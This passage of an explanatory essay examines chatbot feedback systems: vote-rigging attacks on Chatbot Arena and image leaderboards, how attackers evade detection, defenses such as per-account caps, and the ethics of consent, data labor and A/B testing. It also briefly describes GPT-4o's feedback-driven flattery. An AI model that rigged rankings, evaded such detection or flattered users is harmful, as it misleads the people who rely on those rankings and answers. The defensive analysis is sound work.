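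Attackers can also change a model's rank by voting on other models, because the site calculates all its scores together. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who do this, and report that a few hundred false votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes, their method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the target.

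Both teams used simulations to avoid distorting the real rankings, and told Chatbot Arena about the problem months before they published. At the time, the site knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. It had some defenses that the simulations left out, including protection against bots, so a real attack would have been harder than the simulated ones.

Image leaderboards have the same weakness. According to *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026), an attacker could spend around $5.40 generating comparison images and then identify the model behind a picture with about 85 percent accuracy.

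### What Airbnb gained by hiding reviews

Online marketplaces have dealt with dishonest feedback for much longer than chatbot companies. On Airbnb, guests and hosts review each other, and a bad review can make it harder to use the site in future. Holtz and Fradkin's *Tit for Tat?* discusses how two-sided reviewing leads to reciprocity and inflated reputations. A guest who found the shower moldy might still praise the apartment, hoping for a good review from the host or fearing a bad one.

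Until July 2014, Airbnb hosts and guests could read each other's reviews as soon as they were submitted. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes the replacement system, in which both sides had 14 days to write a review and Airbnb published neither until both were in or the time had run out. This meant a host could no longer read a guest's complaint and then retaliate with a worse one.

Airbnb tested the change in a platform-wide experiment. In *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018) report that hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and the exchange of favors. Ratings fell as a result, probably because people had less reason to exaggerate their praise. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other side had written. In an earlier working paper, *The determinants of online review informativeness*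 (2017), they made the stronger claim that the change had eliminated strategic reciprocity.

This is good evidence for temporarily hiding what people write. Airbnb hid reviews for two weeks at most, but it did not need to hide how the system worked. The system works better if people know the rule, because a guest who didn't know that the review would be hidden would still be afraid to mention the mold.

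### How a secret rule can backfire

A bank that keeps its lending rule secret hopes to stop applicants from gaming it. Researchers study this problem under the name *strategic classification*, in which people change how they look to a decision-maker in order to get a favorable decision. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, compare a secret rule with a published one and define the difference as the *price of opacity*:

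price of opacity = error rate when people have to guess the rule − error rate when they know it

If the price is positive, the decision-maker would do better to publish the rule.

For example, suppose people with a credit score of 660 or more reliably repay their loans. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 40 points with tricks such as opening extra credit cards, but they do no more than they think necessary. The bank allows for this by setting its cutoff at 700. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who started at 660 or above can reach 700 and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

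Now suppose the bank keeps the cutoff secret and applicants believe it is 695. Those below 695 who can reach it raise their scores only that far, and those already above it do nothing. Because of this five-point error, the bank rejects everyone who started between 660 and 699, all of whom would have repaid.

Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity could be large in tests with real loan data. Secrecy especially hurt applicants with few social connections, because they could learn from fewer other people's results. The price of opacity can also be negative. If a bank sets its cutoff too low, for example, applicants' wrong guesses may keep out some who would not have repaid.

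Outdated information can cause similar trouble. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analyze a decision-maker who keeps changing a secret rule while people respond to a weighted average of past rules. In the worst case, secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly people forget old rules. When γ is 0.9, that is a factor of ten. This is not a forecast, but it may be relevant to products such as Cursor's Composer, whose users could be reacting to a version that has since been replaced.

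A company that filters out suspicious feedback is also making decisions about people, though neither study is about ratings. Suppose it secretly ignores accounts that only ever press thumbs-down. An honest user who thinks the button is for reporting faults will lose any influence without knowing why, while a careful attacker will add a few thumbs-up to each account as a precaution. Publishing the filter would help the honest user, but the attacker would no longer have to guess. The studies therefore don't show that a company should publish everything.

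### Use, effect and exact weights

A company can tell users that it uses a signal without telling them exactly how much the signal counts. These disclosures differ in how much they help an attacker:

| What the company discloses | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Thumbs ratings help train the chatbot | Almost nothing, because an attacker would assume this |
| Effect | A rating can change the answers other people get | Little, because this is the reason for attacking |
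| Exact weights | How much a thumbs-up adds to the reward, or how many ratings a day make an account suspicious | Which action to repeat, and how often to do it without being caught |

In simulations by De Toni and colleagues, attackers did more damage when they knew the recommender's hidden scores, which estimate how likely each user is to reject each video, than when they had only public like counts. When attackers made up 0.2 percent of users and reported a tenth of the videos they saw, recommendation quality fell by about 10 percent with the hidden scores and about 2 percent with like counts.

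Exact rankings helped attackers on Chatbot Arena too. One defense is to look for accounts that vote very differently from others. In simulations, this caught attackers who voted at random whenever the model they were targeting wasn't in the matchup, but they could avoid detection by following the public ranking in those votes. The site could then catch them by adding random errors to the scores it publishes, but larger errors also make the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

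The fans in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's paper are a partial counterexample, because they promoted their song without knowing any of the recommender's weights. They needed only some song statistics and a general idea of how the recommender learns from playlists. A general description of how a signal works can therefore help a skilled group. But the company would have trouble keeping something so basic secret, since people can work it out from the product or from published research.

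A notice could still give some people the idea of manipulating feedback. Members of an online forum who are angry about a chatbot's answers may never have thought of using its thumbs buttons to change them, and they would learn that from a sentence beside the buttons. This is a better argument for secrecy than the threat from professional attackers, who would find out anyway. How strong it is depends on how easily such a group could succeed, which the company can control without secrecy.

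### Defenses that work even when people know about them

The 2025 leaderboard study gives a simple formula for the cost of an attack:

cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the software that recognizes the model

Without defenses, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for the software, about $440. Defenses raise the cost of accounts and actions. Moving a model from fifth place to fourth takes 18,000 conversations, so a limit of 100 conversations per account would force the attacker to get 180 accounts. Requiring a login linked to a phone number would make each account more expensive but cost most honest users nothing, since they already have a phone. It could also change how people vote, because they would no longer be anonymous.

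The site could make each action more expensive by requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, but attackers can pay services to solve these. Rejecting questions that someone has already used may work better. The researchers estimate that preparing each new question would cost an attacker about $2.20. If all 18,000 conversations needed a new question, moving up one place would cost nearly $40,000. These measures wouldn't stop someone who could afford to hire many real people, but they would make cheating much less attractive.

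A company can also cap the influence of each account. Suppose 1,000 people each rate a chatbot's new tone once, and 60 percent approve. An attacker then uses one account to send 500 thumbs-down. Approval falls to 40 percent if every rating counts, but only to 59.9 percent if each account counts once. With that cap, the attacker would need 500 accounts to do the same damage. Companies that detach ratings from accounts could still apply a cap if they did so before removing the user ID.

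The idea dates back to at least 2009, when *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* cited a design called the influence limiter. De Toni and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which each user's "Not Interested" clicks affect only that user's filter. This reduced the harm in their tests because false reports no longer tightened everyone else's filter.

Checks for unusual behavior are less dependable. Min and colleagues tried suspending accounts that gave the same response 100 times in a row, which removed 80 percent of the gain from one simple kind of attack, but attackers could avoid suspension by varying their votes. They also tried discarding votes for a model over an opponent that would normally beat it, but their best attacks still raised the target model by at least six places.

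These checks can also silence honest people with unusual tastes, such as the two niche readers in the example. A cap is fairer to them because it limits how often each person's feedback counts, regardless of their taste. It also stops heavy users from dominating the results.

Honest feedback also helps defend against manipulation, because false ratings do the most damage where honest ones are rare. If an attacker had added 40 false ratings to the roughly 200 in the Cider Chat study, one in six would have been false. If a notice had persuaded honest users to give three times as many ratings, the false share would have fallen to one in 16, provided the extra ratings were as careful as the original ones.

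## What users are owed, and why

European law requires a chatbot company to tell Marta, the user with the tax form, that it trains on her personal data. She may be owed more than that, such as an explanation before she clicks or a way to refuse. People who want more disclosure appeal to consent, to the unpaid work users do, to the wrong of manipulation, and to the rater's responsibility to others. Marta pressed thumbs-down on a wrong answer, clicked for a new answer, and was in an A/B test without knowing it. Each argument fits some of these three situations better than others.

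### Consent to unexpected uses

One argument is that people should control unexpected uses of their behavior. Marta clicked for another answer because she needed one. If the company also counts the click against the first answer, it uses her behavior for a purpose she did not have in mind.

Many users seem to share this view. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cared most about companies asking them in advance and removing personal information. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", people who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew enough and had the chance. One interviewee insisted that continuing to contribute should not count as consent, since the only way to refuse was to leave the platform.

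Marta's thumbs-down comes closest to consent. She meant to tell the company that the answer was bad, though perhaps not to send it a conversation about her taxes. When she retried, she did not mean to tell the company anything. In the A/B test, she did nothing that could count as agreeing, unless accepting the terms of service is enough.

The usual objection, that every business learns from its customers without asking, is a good defense of counting how many people retry but a weaker defense of training on Marta's conversation. A baker who sees the rye bread go unsold will bake less of it, and nobody thinks the baker has wronged anyone. But bakers don't keep transcripts of what customers tell them about their debts. Customers also know roughly how a bakery works, while few people could guess that a retry counts as a judgment.

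Another objection is that constant requests make people overlook the important ones. If a chatbot asked permission to record each retry, Marta would soon agree to everything without reading, including the request that mattered. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* also warns that notice and consent have protected online privacy poorly, and that chatbots are complex enough to make meaningful consent difficult. The argument from consent is therefore most convincing if companies ask rarely, about surprising or personal uses, and inform people about the rest.

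### Unpaid work

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that users help create the value of AI systems and should share in it. In a Brookings piece of the same title, members of the team give the example of a listener telling Alexa to skip a song. The listener only wants different music, but the company profits from what its algorithms learn. The team members propose "data labor unions" that could bargain with companies over payment and call strikes.

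*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) applies a similar argument to feedback on language models. Rating or rewriting answers takes time, and companies that once paid crowdworkers to do it can get users to do it for free.

*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labor as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". It distinguishes between knowing that a company captures the activity and knowing how the company makes money from the record. Marta probably knows that the company captures her thumbs-down, but not what the rating is for. She may know neither of these things about the retry. The A/B test gives her no extra work, but it makes her ordinary clicks more useful to the company, which can use them to choose between two versions.

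Defenders of the current arrangement reply that the exchange is fair. The company spends money to give Marta free help with her taxes, and in return it gets a few clicks, some of which she would have made anyway. Her share of the feedback's value would also be small. If feedback were worth $1 billion a year to a company with 500 million users, an equal split would give each user $2 a year.

The reply does not cover people who pay, and Anthropic's 2025 request to train on users' chats went to subscribers as well as free users. The exchange is also hard to call fair when users think the chatbot is simply free, because they cannot decide whether the service is worth what they give up.

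Part of the complaint is also that each user's data is worth too little for them to bargain alone, since a company can lose any one user's feedback without noticing. Li and colleagues point out that some groups, such as people who write in languages that are rare in training data, have more leverage because their data is hard to replace. But they add that knowing about the work does not always give people power over it. For example, crowdworkers sometimes complete tasks that violate their privacy because they need the income.

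The data-as-labor argument is mainly a case for collective bargaining, and a notice alone would do little to bring that about. But the argument does give companies a reason to disclose that they benefit commercially from users' reactions, because users can't withhold or bargain over something they don't know they are providing. Some users might contribute less once they know. Li and colleagues cite contributors to Wikidata, a free public database, who said they would lose motivation if others used their work mainly for profit.

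### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses to steer their decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgment, and coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. In both cases the person knows what is happening, whereas someone who has been manipulated doesn't fully understand why they acted as they did.

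In one example from Susser and colleagues, your friends know that you worry about your weight and want you to stop drinking. They secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide to stay sober. The researchers consider this manipulation even though you would agree that staying sober was the better decision. If your friends had openly waved martinis in front of you, they would have been tempting you but not manipulating you.

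By this definition, a company does not manipulate Marta by recording her thumbs-down or her retry, because the recording does not influence her. But the company could manipulate users later if it learned from such signals that a warm apology stops people complaining, and trained the chatbot to apologize instead of fixing its tax advice. It would then be using some users' reactions to steer others without their knowledge.

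An A/B test can be manipulative, since the company changes what people see to change what they do. A version that makes users feel guilty about ending a conversation would be manipulative if they didn't notice the tactic. A test of two layouts for tax instructions is just as hidden, but it doesn't exploit any weakness in the users.

Some philosophers think manipulation can be open. Anne Barnhill, for example, counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who recognizes a guilt trip either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for a bad reason but still makes the decision themselves.

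Disclosure may not be enough for chatbots. People can know that a chatbot learned to please them and still not notice when it is doing so. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labeling flattering replies as AI-generated did not reduce their effect on people's judgment. A notice can therefore end the secrecy without protecting people much, so the argument from manipulation also supports limiting what companies train chatbots to do.

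### Effects on strangers

If Marta marks down a correct answer because it tells her she owes money, she makes the chatbot slightly less likely to tell other users the truth. She can't take those users into account if she thinks she is only adjusting her own chatbot. The company therefore has a reason to tell her that her ratings affect other users, for their sake as well as hers.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a single unanticipated click can change a model, and that users often do such work without consent or acknowledgment. Any duties raters have to one another are hard to fulfill if people don't know what their clicks do, though the paper does not argue that raters have such duties.

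This argument is strongest for the thumbs-down, because Marta could think twice before pressing the button. She could do less with knowledge about retries, since she still needs a correct answer and nobody would want her to accept a wrong one for the sake of the company's data. In the A/B test, she helps other users most by behaving normally, which may be easier if she doesn't know about the test.

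Companies can reply that combining millions of ratings harms no one, because nobody learns anything about Marta and her rating changes almost nothing. If that is true, she has little to feel responsible for.

The reply is reasonable on privacy if the totals really are anonymous, but totals can still do harm. Each thumbs-up for the flattering GPT-4o was insignificant, yet OpenAI thought that users' feedback had probably made the flattery worse. Similarly, one vote rarely changes an election, but people would be outraged to learn that a form they took for a customer survey had been a ballot.

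Most of the responsibility still belongs to the company, which decides how much ratings count and can test the trained model before releasing it. Telling Marta that her ratings affect strangers would not make a bad model her fault.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, another saw fewer containing negative words, and comparison groups had posts left out at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

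Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. The effect was tiny, but the paper caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that the study had gone through no meaningful outside ethical review.

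The researchers had argued that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy amounted to informed consent. But the journal's editor, Verma (2014), wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. He also explained that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on people. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its review program did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

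The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014) quotes Kramer, a Facebook employee, defending the study. He wrote that the company cared about its emotional impact and wanted to investigate the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out.

Grimmelmann (2015), a law professor, compared Facebook's study with one in which the dating site OkCupid deliberately matched some incompatible people. University researchers doing similar work would typically have needed informed consent and approval from an ethics board, and Grimmelmann considered it a problem that the companies had neither. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that his reading of the law could make even basic tests of website designs illegal. It added that Facebook and OkCupid were trying to improve their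 services rather than doing research meant to add to general knowledge.

Part of the dispute came from different professional habits. In *Ethical Culture Clashes in Social Media Research* (2015), Grimmelmann observes that academics design experiences for research participants, while companies design them for users, who don't always think about how deliberate the design is. A university can therefore treat an altered feed as an experiment on people while a company treats the same feed as routine product work.

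The possible harm from a test is a better guide to what its subjects are owed than the test's purpose. If a chatbot company tested a gloomier chatbot on Marta, she would feel no better for learning that it had no plans to publish the results. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* also bases its advice on possible harm. It considers most A/B tests low-risk but recommends more care with sensitive topics and with methods that people might find deceptive. In those cases, researchers should consider getting consent beforehand, or explaining the test afterward if advance notice would spoil it.

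By that standard, Facebook should have asked for consent or at least told people afterward. The measured effect was small, but the researchers could not have been sure of that in advance, and they were testing whether they could change people's moods.

### Objecting to a test but not to either version

A company that runs no test still has to choose a version, and it usually gives that version to everyone without asking. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, Meyer (2015) thinks it is a mistake to be more suspicious of a company that compares two versions than of one that imposes either untested. She calls this the "A/B illusion" and argues that responsible companies should test constantly.

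Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. Each participant read about one of three choices: the director printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, put them on posters, or randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

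In the studies where the researchers analyzed people's comments, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained that patients or others affected had not been asked or told. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a decision-maker imposing one policy on everyone made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected in that case either.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is objectionable to 30 percent, but an experiment that hands out both at random is objectionable to 60 percent, even if none of them dislike experiments. The three researchers reanalyzed seven of the scenarios and found that people rated the experiments about the same as the policy they liked least (3.48 and 3.44). They also point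 out that the OkCupid test was objectionable because it involved lying to customers about how well they matched.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to judge two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment lower than their less preferred policy. About 24 percent of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, while 44 percent ranked the experiment worst, 37 percent ranked it best.

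The effect does not appear in every study. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) reports that another team replicated one of the original studies but got mixed results in six modified versions. Bas and colleagues argue that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why the results were mixed.

These studies weaken the case against A/B tests of harmless options. If the company could fairly give either layout of the tax instructions to everyone, Marta has no extra reason to complain about getting one at random. A test can also protect people, since a bad version reaches fewer of them than a full release would.

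But the studies do not justify companies keeping quiet. Nobody asked for consent in either situation, so a consistent person could object to both. A secret test is also harder to criticize than a general release. When OpenAI gave everyone the flattering GPT-4o, users could compare answers and complain within days. Someone who gets a strange answer in a small test may have no one to compare it with.

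Asking for consent can also ruin a test. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment on how a social network should respond to abusive accounts. The researchers worried that people would act differently if they knew about the study, and that those who agreed to take part would not be typical. Their reviewers decided that the terms of service were transparent enough. The risk of distorted results is a fair reason not to announce such a test beforehand, but it doesn't justify staying silent afterward.

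The DETOUR Act, a proposed US law, would have required notice and consent for any behavioral or psychological experiment on an online service's users, including A/B tests, according to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024). An article in Communications of the ACM explains why a rule this broad would be excessive. Few people would object to a test of link colors, and consent makes little sense when no harm is possible. Hundreds of such notices would also make it harder for users to spot the one about a test that alters people's moods.

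### Different duties for different signals

The parts of these arguments that survive the objections support different duties in Marta's three situations:

| | What the company should tell her | What choice she should have |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Before she sends it, that it may train the shared chatbot and include the conversation | To report a bad answer without giving the conversation for training |
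| Retry | That the company may treat retries as judgments and train on them | To retry without contributing to training |
| A/B test | That it runs tests, and afterward what any sensitive test changed | To refuse tests that could do more than trivial harm |

Explicit feedback is a message, so people should know what they are sending and can reasonably bear some responsibility for it. Implicit feedback, such as a retry, is much harder to avoid, so a setting that stops the training helps Marta more than a detailed explanation.

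Personalization usually calls for less disclosure than training a shared model, because its effects fall mainly on the rater. But it can be more dangerous when it singles out people's weaknesses. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model gave harmful encouragement only to the few users who responded well to it. A company that personalizes for mood or loneliness should have to meet a higher standard than one that personalizes for tone.

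Children need protection that doesn't depend on a notice. A nine-year-old can press a thumbs-up but can't be expected to weigh its effect on a model, and a parent can't supervise every click. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 news report about a leaked Facebook document explaining how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when the teenagers felt stressed or like failures. Facebook called the report misleading and said its analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Even a clear notice would have done little to justify such targeting, because it would have left the teenagers to protect themselves when they were most vulnerable.

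Adults in distress are temporarily in a similar position. Someone who is panicking may approve of an answer because it confirms their fears. Ignoring their feedback completely would also be wrong, since the company might miss a dangerous answer. It could have staff review these conversations for possible faults while keeping the users' approval out of the reward signal.

### Uses that disclosure cannot justify

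Some uses may be wrong however well a company discloses them. A companion app could give honest notice that it trains its characters to make lonely people reluctant to log off. Some users would never read the notice, and some who did would already be too attached to leave. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the app might not be manipulating users who understand the notice, but it would still be profiting from their loneliness.

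Limits on use can protect people whom notices can't, including those who skip the notice and strangers who receive a model trained on other people's reactions. A limit can restrict what a model is trained to do without restricting what the company records. For example, a company could be allowed to count return visits to check whether a new version is crashing, but not to reward a children's chatbot for causing them. It could also promise never to train on conversations that people send only to report a fault, and never to run tests meant to make people feel worse.

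The main objection is that such limits are paternalistic. Adults are free to enjoy absorbing novels and games, and many would choose a companion that is hard to put down. Dependence is also hard to distinguish from enjoyment in the data, since a long conversation could be a sign of either. Banning all rewards for engagement would probably prevent some improvements that users want.

This is a good reason to keep the limits narrow. They are easiest to justify when the people affected can't protect themselves, or when the company intends the harm. The subject also matters. Susser and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate some outside influence on what they buy but should want less on their politics. A shopping assistant could reasonably learn which descriptions of shoes people like, but a chatbot that learned which political claims they like could end up telling each person they were right.

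Companies should not set these limits alone, because they profit from the uses in question. The approach recommended in the 2025 article *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* could also apply to training. A panel of users, including some who had become dependent on a chatbot, could help set the limits. Users can't check from inside a chat whether companies keep to them, but an independent auditor could inspect the reward signals and their weights in confidence, without giving attackers the details that a public notice would reveal.

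## What users read and understand, and how a notice could work

Telling Marta what happens to her thumbs-down helps only if she reads and understands the notice. Most research on whether people do so is discouraging, but much of it concerns long contracts, and a notice about a rating can be a few sentences long.

### What people know about feeds and chatbots

Eslami and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 Facebook users for *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds*. More than half did not know that an algorithm chose which of their friends' posts they saw. When a friend's posts were missing, some thought the friend had decided to exclude them. Months after learning about the algorithm, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control.

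Such ignorance is probably rarer now, since most of the TikTok users Haupt and colleagues surveyed try to steer their feeds. But people can know that a feed learns from them without knowing how to correct it. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports that 44 percent of 300 American YouTube users did not know the site had a "Not interested" button. TikTok has a similar button, but users have to open the share menu or press and hold a video to find it. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice that the best way to shape a feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app".

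Many chatbot users seem unaware that their data can be used for training. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About 54 percent did not know that their data could be used to improve a model, 36 percent knew, and the rest did not believe their data was used this way. Only 14 percent knew they could opt out, while 77 percent weren't sure.

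In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, a similar share, 53 percent, did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 58 percent were uncomfortable with such training. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and runs a rival chat service, so it benefits from results like these. Its sample also included people who don't use chatbots, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether awareness has changed since 2024.

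Both surveys asked about conversations, so they don't show how many people know that companies may also train on ratings and retries.

### How few people read the terms

Companies disclose training mainly in documents that hardly anyone opens. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. At that rate, if a chatbot gained a million new users, one or two thousand would open its terms.

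In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. 74 percent skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join". Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken 30 minutes to read. In a later study described by York University (2022), 77.6 percent agreed to the privacy policy without opening it, and 83.4 percent accepted terms of service under which they would give up a kidney.

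Participants may have been careless because they trusted the researchers or did not plan to use the network. But the software shoppers were considering real purchases and read even less.

### The case against relying on disclosure

Legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring disclosure seldom achieve their purpose, because people face too many notices, each too long, about decisions they would rather not study. Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) writes in *A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* that the law relies heavily on disclosures to protect consumers, even though scholars widely agree that disclosures do not affect what consumers do.

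Making the text easier to notice may not solve this. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, points out that disclosure works only if more people read the terms and reading them affects their decisions. In her data on software shoppers, displaying license agreements more prominently hardly increased the number of readers, and reading an agreement did not seem to affect whether people bought the product.

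Knowing how much data chatbots can access does not necessarily stop people from using them either. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a study of chatbots in group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Discord. Many participants underestimated how much data the chatbots could access, including deleted messages. But even highly aware users typically kept using the chatbots because they were useful.

That last result is only weak evidence that disclosure fails. People who decide that a chatbot is worth using can still act on what they know, for example by not rating a conversation about their health. A software shopper who dislikes a license usually has to accept it or give up the product, whereas Marta can keep using her chatbot without pressing the thumbs button.

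Customers aren't the only people who use disclosures. A journalist or a service such as ConductAtlas can compare an old policy with a new one, and the FTC can hold a company to a promise that few customers have read. These uses are a good reason to keep the long documents, but they don't help someone who is about to press a button.

### Short notices at the moment of action

The timing of a privacy notice seems to affect how well people remember it. In *The Impact of Timing on the Salience of Smartphone App Privacy Notices*, Balebako, Schaub and colleagues (2015) had people try a quiz app and showed them a notice in the app store, when the app started, while they were using it, or afterward. People remembered the notice better when they saw it during use than when they saw it in the store. Improving the store notice helped, but people still remembered it less well than the one shown during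 use.

A well-timed message can also prompt people to act. For *Your Location Has Been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues gave a small group of Android users a tool for controlling what their apps could access. After a week, participants began to receive messages reporting how often apps had collected data such as their location. In response, 95 percent reviewed their settings and 58 percent restricted some of them further.

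These messages had advantages that a notice about ratings may lack. A number like 5,398 is surprising, and participants already had a tool for acting on it. A notice beside a thumbs icon could plausibly work as well, but this is unproven because neither study tested feedback buttons.

Adults read roughly 250 to 280 words a minute, so the people who read NameDrop's privacy policy had time for about 300 words in the 73 seconds they spent on it. A 60-word notice takes about 14 seconds to read. But most people skipped NameDrop's policy entirely, so the most important fact should be visible without a click.

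### Lessons from the eBay prototype

Frik and colleagues, who found that current products explain little about feedback, also drew up design recommendations and tested a prototype. Three of the recommendations matter most for a notice:

- Explain what the company will collect with the feedback, how it will use it and who can see it.
- Put a short disclaimer where people decide, for example next to the "Submit" button, with a link to a page about feedback and not to the general privacy policy.
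- Let people withdraw feedback, at least for five to ten seconds after sending it.

In the prototype, clicking a thumb icon opened a form, and users could press "Send" without filling in any details. The form gives people a chance to read the disclaimer before they send the rating. It also adds a click, and some people will close the form without sending anything. A company could lose fewer ratings by showing the full form only the first few times and keeping a short label beside the icons after that.

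The 13 eBay users who tested the prototype all found its privacy disclaimer generally clear, though some said they probably wouldn't read it in real life. Reading it mostly did not change how they felt about feedback collection, and only a few thought it had improved their understanding.

One possible reason is that the disclaimer told many participants little that was new, since they already expected a rating to include part of the conversation. Another is that participants were imagining complaints about shopping tools. A person who had just told a chatbot about a miscarriage might react differently to learning that a thumbs-up would send the whole conversation. The study had too few participants to show which explanation is right.

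Frik and colleagues also showed participants a switch for sending feedback without their user ID. Some saw the privacy benefit, but most were not very worried about being identified. A few doubted that the switch would do anything, and a few others thought it was for requesting a reply. A more precise label might clear up the confusion about replies, but it would not convince people who expect the company to take their data anyway.

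After sending a rating, participants saw a thank-you message for six seconds, with an "Unsend" link that let them withdraw their feedback. Many did not notice the link until the researchers pointed it out. Several could imagine needing it, for example after sending something "in the heat of the moment". Most thought six seconds was enough time to decide, though some wanted ten.

Six seconds is enough time to correct a slip, but it doesn't help someone who remembers an hour later that the conversation contained their tax number. A company could show users the ratings they have sent and let them delete any of these before training begins. A company that detaches ratings from accounts could store a random deletion code on the user's device, which would let the company find the rating without recording whose it was.

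One argument Frik and colleagues give for disclaimers is that people rarely read small print, but its presence builds trust because they feel they could find out more if they wanted to. This argument deserves some caution, because that trust helps the company whether or not the small print is any good. If a disclaimer makes people more trusting without making them better informed, they may send conversations they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

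### When the button does less than its label suggests

A notice can also mislead people by describing a control that hardly works. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested this on YouTube in 2022. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and for each volunteer this button secretly triggered one of YouTube's own controls, chosen at random. The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones:

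| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

According to DataEthics.eu, 39.3 percent of the volunteers surveyed already felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations. One participant told Mozilla, "Eventually it always comes back."

Liu and colleagues reached a much more favorable result for "Not interested," the button that did worst in Mozilla's test. In August 2022 they had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a political or antireligious topic, then try to get rid of recommendations on that topic. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of these recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods significantly reduced the recommendations beside a playing video.

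The two results conflict less than they appear to. The automated accounts clicked the button every time the topic appeared on their homepage and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally, and some may have watched videos like the ones they had rejected. The studies also used different measures, with Liu and colleagues counting videos from fixed lists of channels and Mozilla counting videos similar to the rejected ones. The button can probably reduce unwanted recommendations a lot for a very persistent user, but only a little for an ordinary one.

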